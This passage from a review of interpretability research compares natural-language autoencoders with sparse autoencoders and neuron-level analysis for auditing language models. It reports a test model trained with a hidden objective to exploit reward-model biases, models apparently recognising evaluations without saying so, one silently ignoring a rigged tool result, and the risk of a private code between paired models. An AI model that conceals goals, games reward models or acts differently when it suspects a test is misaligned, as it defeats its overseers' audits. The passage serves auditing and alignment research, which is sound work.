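- The reconstructor reads only z and produces a new activation, R(z).

Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², the same squared error that an SAE minimises. The reconstructor learns to approximate h more closely from the verbaliser's descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error. These descriptions replace the SAE's list of feature strengths.

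Without preparation, copies of the model produce nonsense at this task, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The pair then explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

The loss does not require the description z to make sense to a person, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on a description's meaning and very little on its exact wording.

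### What the descriptions added in auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the eventual language long before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

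In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. The SAE supported this explanation, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description suggested that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. When Claude rewrote test prompts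 to be more realistic, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same.

These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. On a blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the model's own words did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs and SAEs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective, as in the four-team game, was to exploit mistakes in reward models. The model had learned about these mistakes from invented documents describing an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited such biases.

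The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause even without access to the model's training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented their shared explanation. In earlier experiments, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the documents, but an auditor who has the documents to train on could simply search them.

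The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because its verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the planted objective, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When a description named the study, the name may have come from the verbaliser's memory rather than the activation. Such a description would still help an auditor, but it would be weak evidence of what the model represented at that token.

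The benefit was limited in other ways too. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents with the NLA found about as many of the individual habits as agents without it. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA.

### Can the descriptions mislead?

NLA descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method.

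These tests cover only claims about the text, so they can't check a claim that the model "suspects a test". The preparation may also encourage such claims, because Claude's instructions for the summaries were to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about". The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE calculates its feature strengths from the activation with a fixed formula, which leaves less room for invention, although a wrong label can still mislead a person.

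The other drawback of NLAs is how much computation they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer texts, let alone for monitoring a whole training run, where SAEs and probes need little enough computation to be realistic options.

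### Are single neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for this, including the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples.

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, was one of the standard cases, and its last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata trained a version with a more modern architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular types of car. Superposition would have predicted neurons that combine unrelated things.

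Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Since this neuron started with a surface pattern and extended to a meaning, a label for either alone would be incomplete.

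A companion study of November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, tested the idea on a newer Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the strong activations do most of the work. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

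- A language model used them to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- Text written from the description could make the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is weak because, as with SAE labels, even a wrong description can do well against random passages. The other two are harder to pass with a wrong description.

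Other groups have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used neurons to trace how a model produces its output. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

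If this holds up, the original argument for SAEs is much weaker. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training a dictionary, choosing a sparsity budget or accounting for what the reconstruction leaves out. It would also avoid feature absorption, a side effect of training for sparsity.

But a neuron that responds to only one thing can still be responding to the word "wait", so interpretable neurons would still leave the problem of separating meaning from wording. Neurons also exist only in certain parts of each layer, while many SAEs and probes read the residual stream, which collects the output of many neurons. A concept such as harmful intent may be easy to find there as one direction even if no single neuron represents it.

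### Do different SAEs find the same features?

Another objection to SAEs is that their features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random initial weights. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't rule out that another training run would have produced one.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more hopeful account. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set, and prove that an SAE of limited size tends to recover the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. If an SAE has m features, the right sparsity budget and a loss close to the best possible, it recovers every atom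 for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Suppose C is 2. If T(m) is 0.01, the SAE recovers every atom present in at least 2% of texts. A larger SAE with a T(m) of 0.001 keeps all of those and adds the atoms present in at least 0.2%. The proof requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, though a second version allows one atom to imply another.

Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

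They also found absorption that reversed in larger SAEs. In an SAE with 512 features, the feature for texts starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, its counterpart fired on only 24%, because a more specific feature fired instead. With 131,072 features, the figure was back to 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that low sparsity budgets cause many of the problems with SAEs.

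These results don't directly contradict Paulo and Belrose, because Peng and colleagues varied the SAE's size and training text but never the random initialization alone. They also tested only embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for search. An SAE on such a model doesn't encode individual tokens, which is the source of many surface features in ordinary SAEs. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of language models next.

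Stable features also needn't be semantic. The feature for texts starting with "a" is about spelling, and it survives in the largest dictionary.

If the theory does extend to language models, the rarest atoms will be the last to appear, which is a problem for auditors. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where the few directions that most SAEs recovered were nearly all common. It may also explain why the SAE in Anthropic's audit had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear one for reward-model bias, which general text seldom discusses. A larger dictionary would help only if its training text contained the rare concept often enough.
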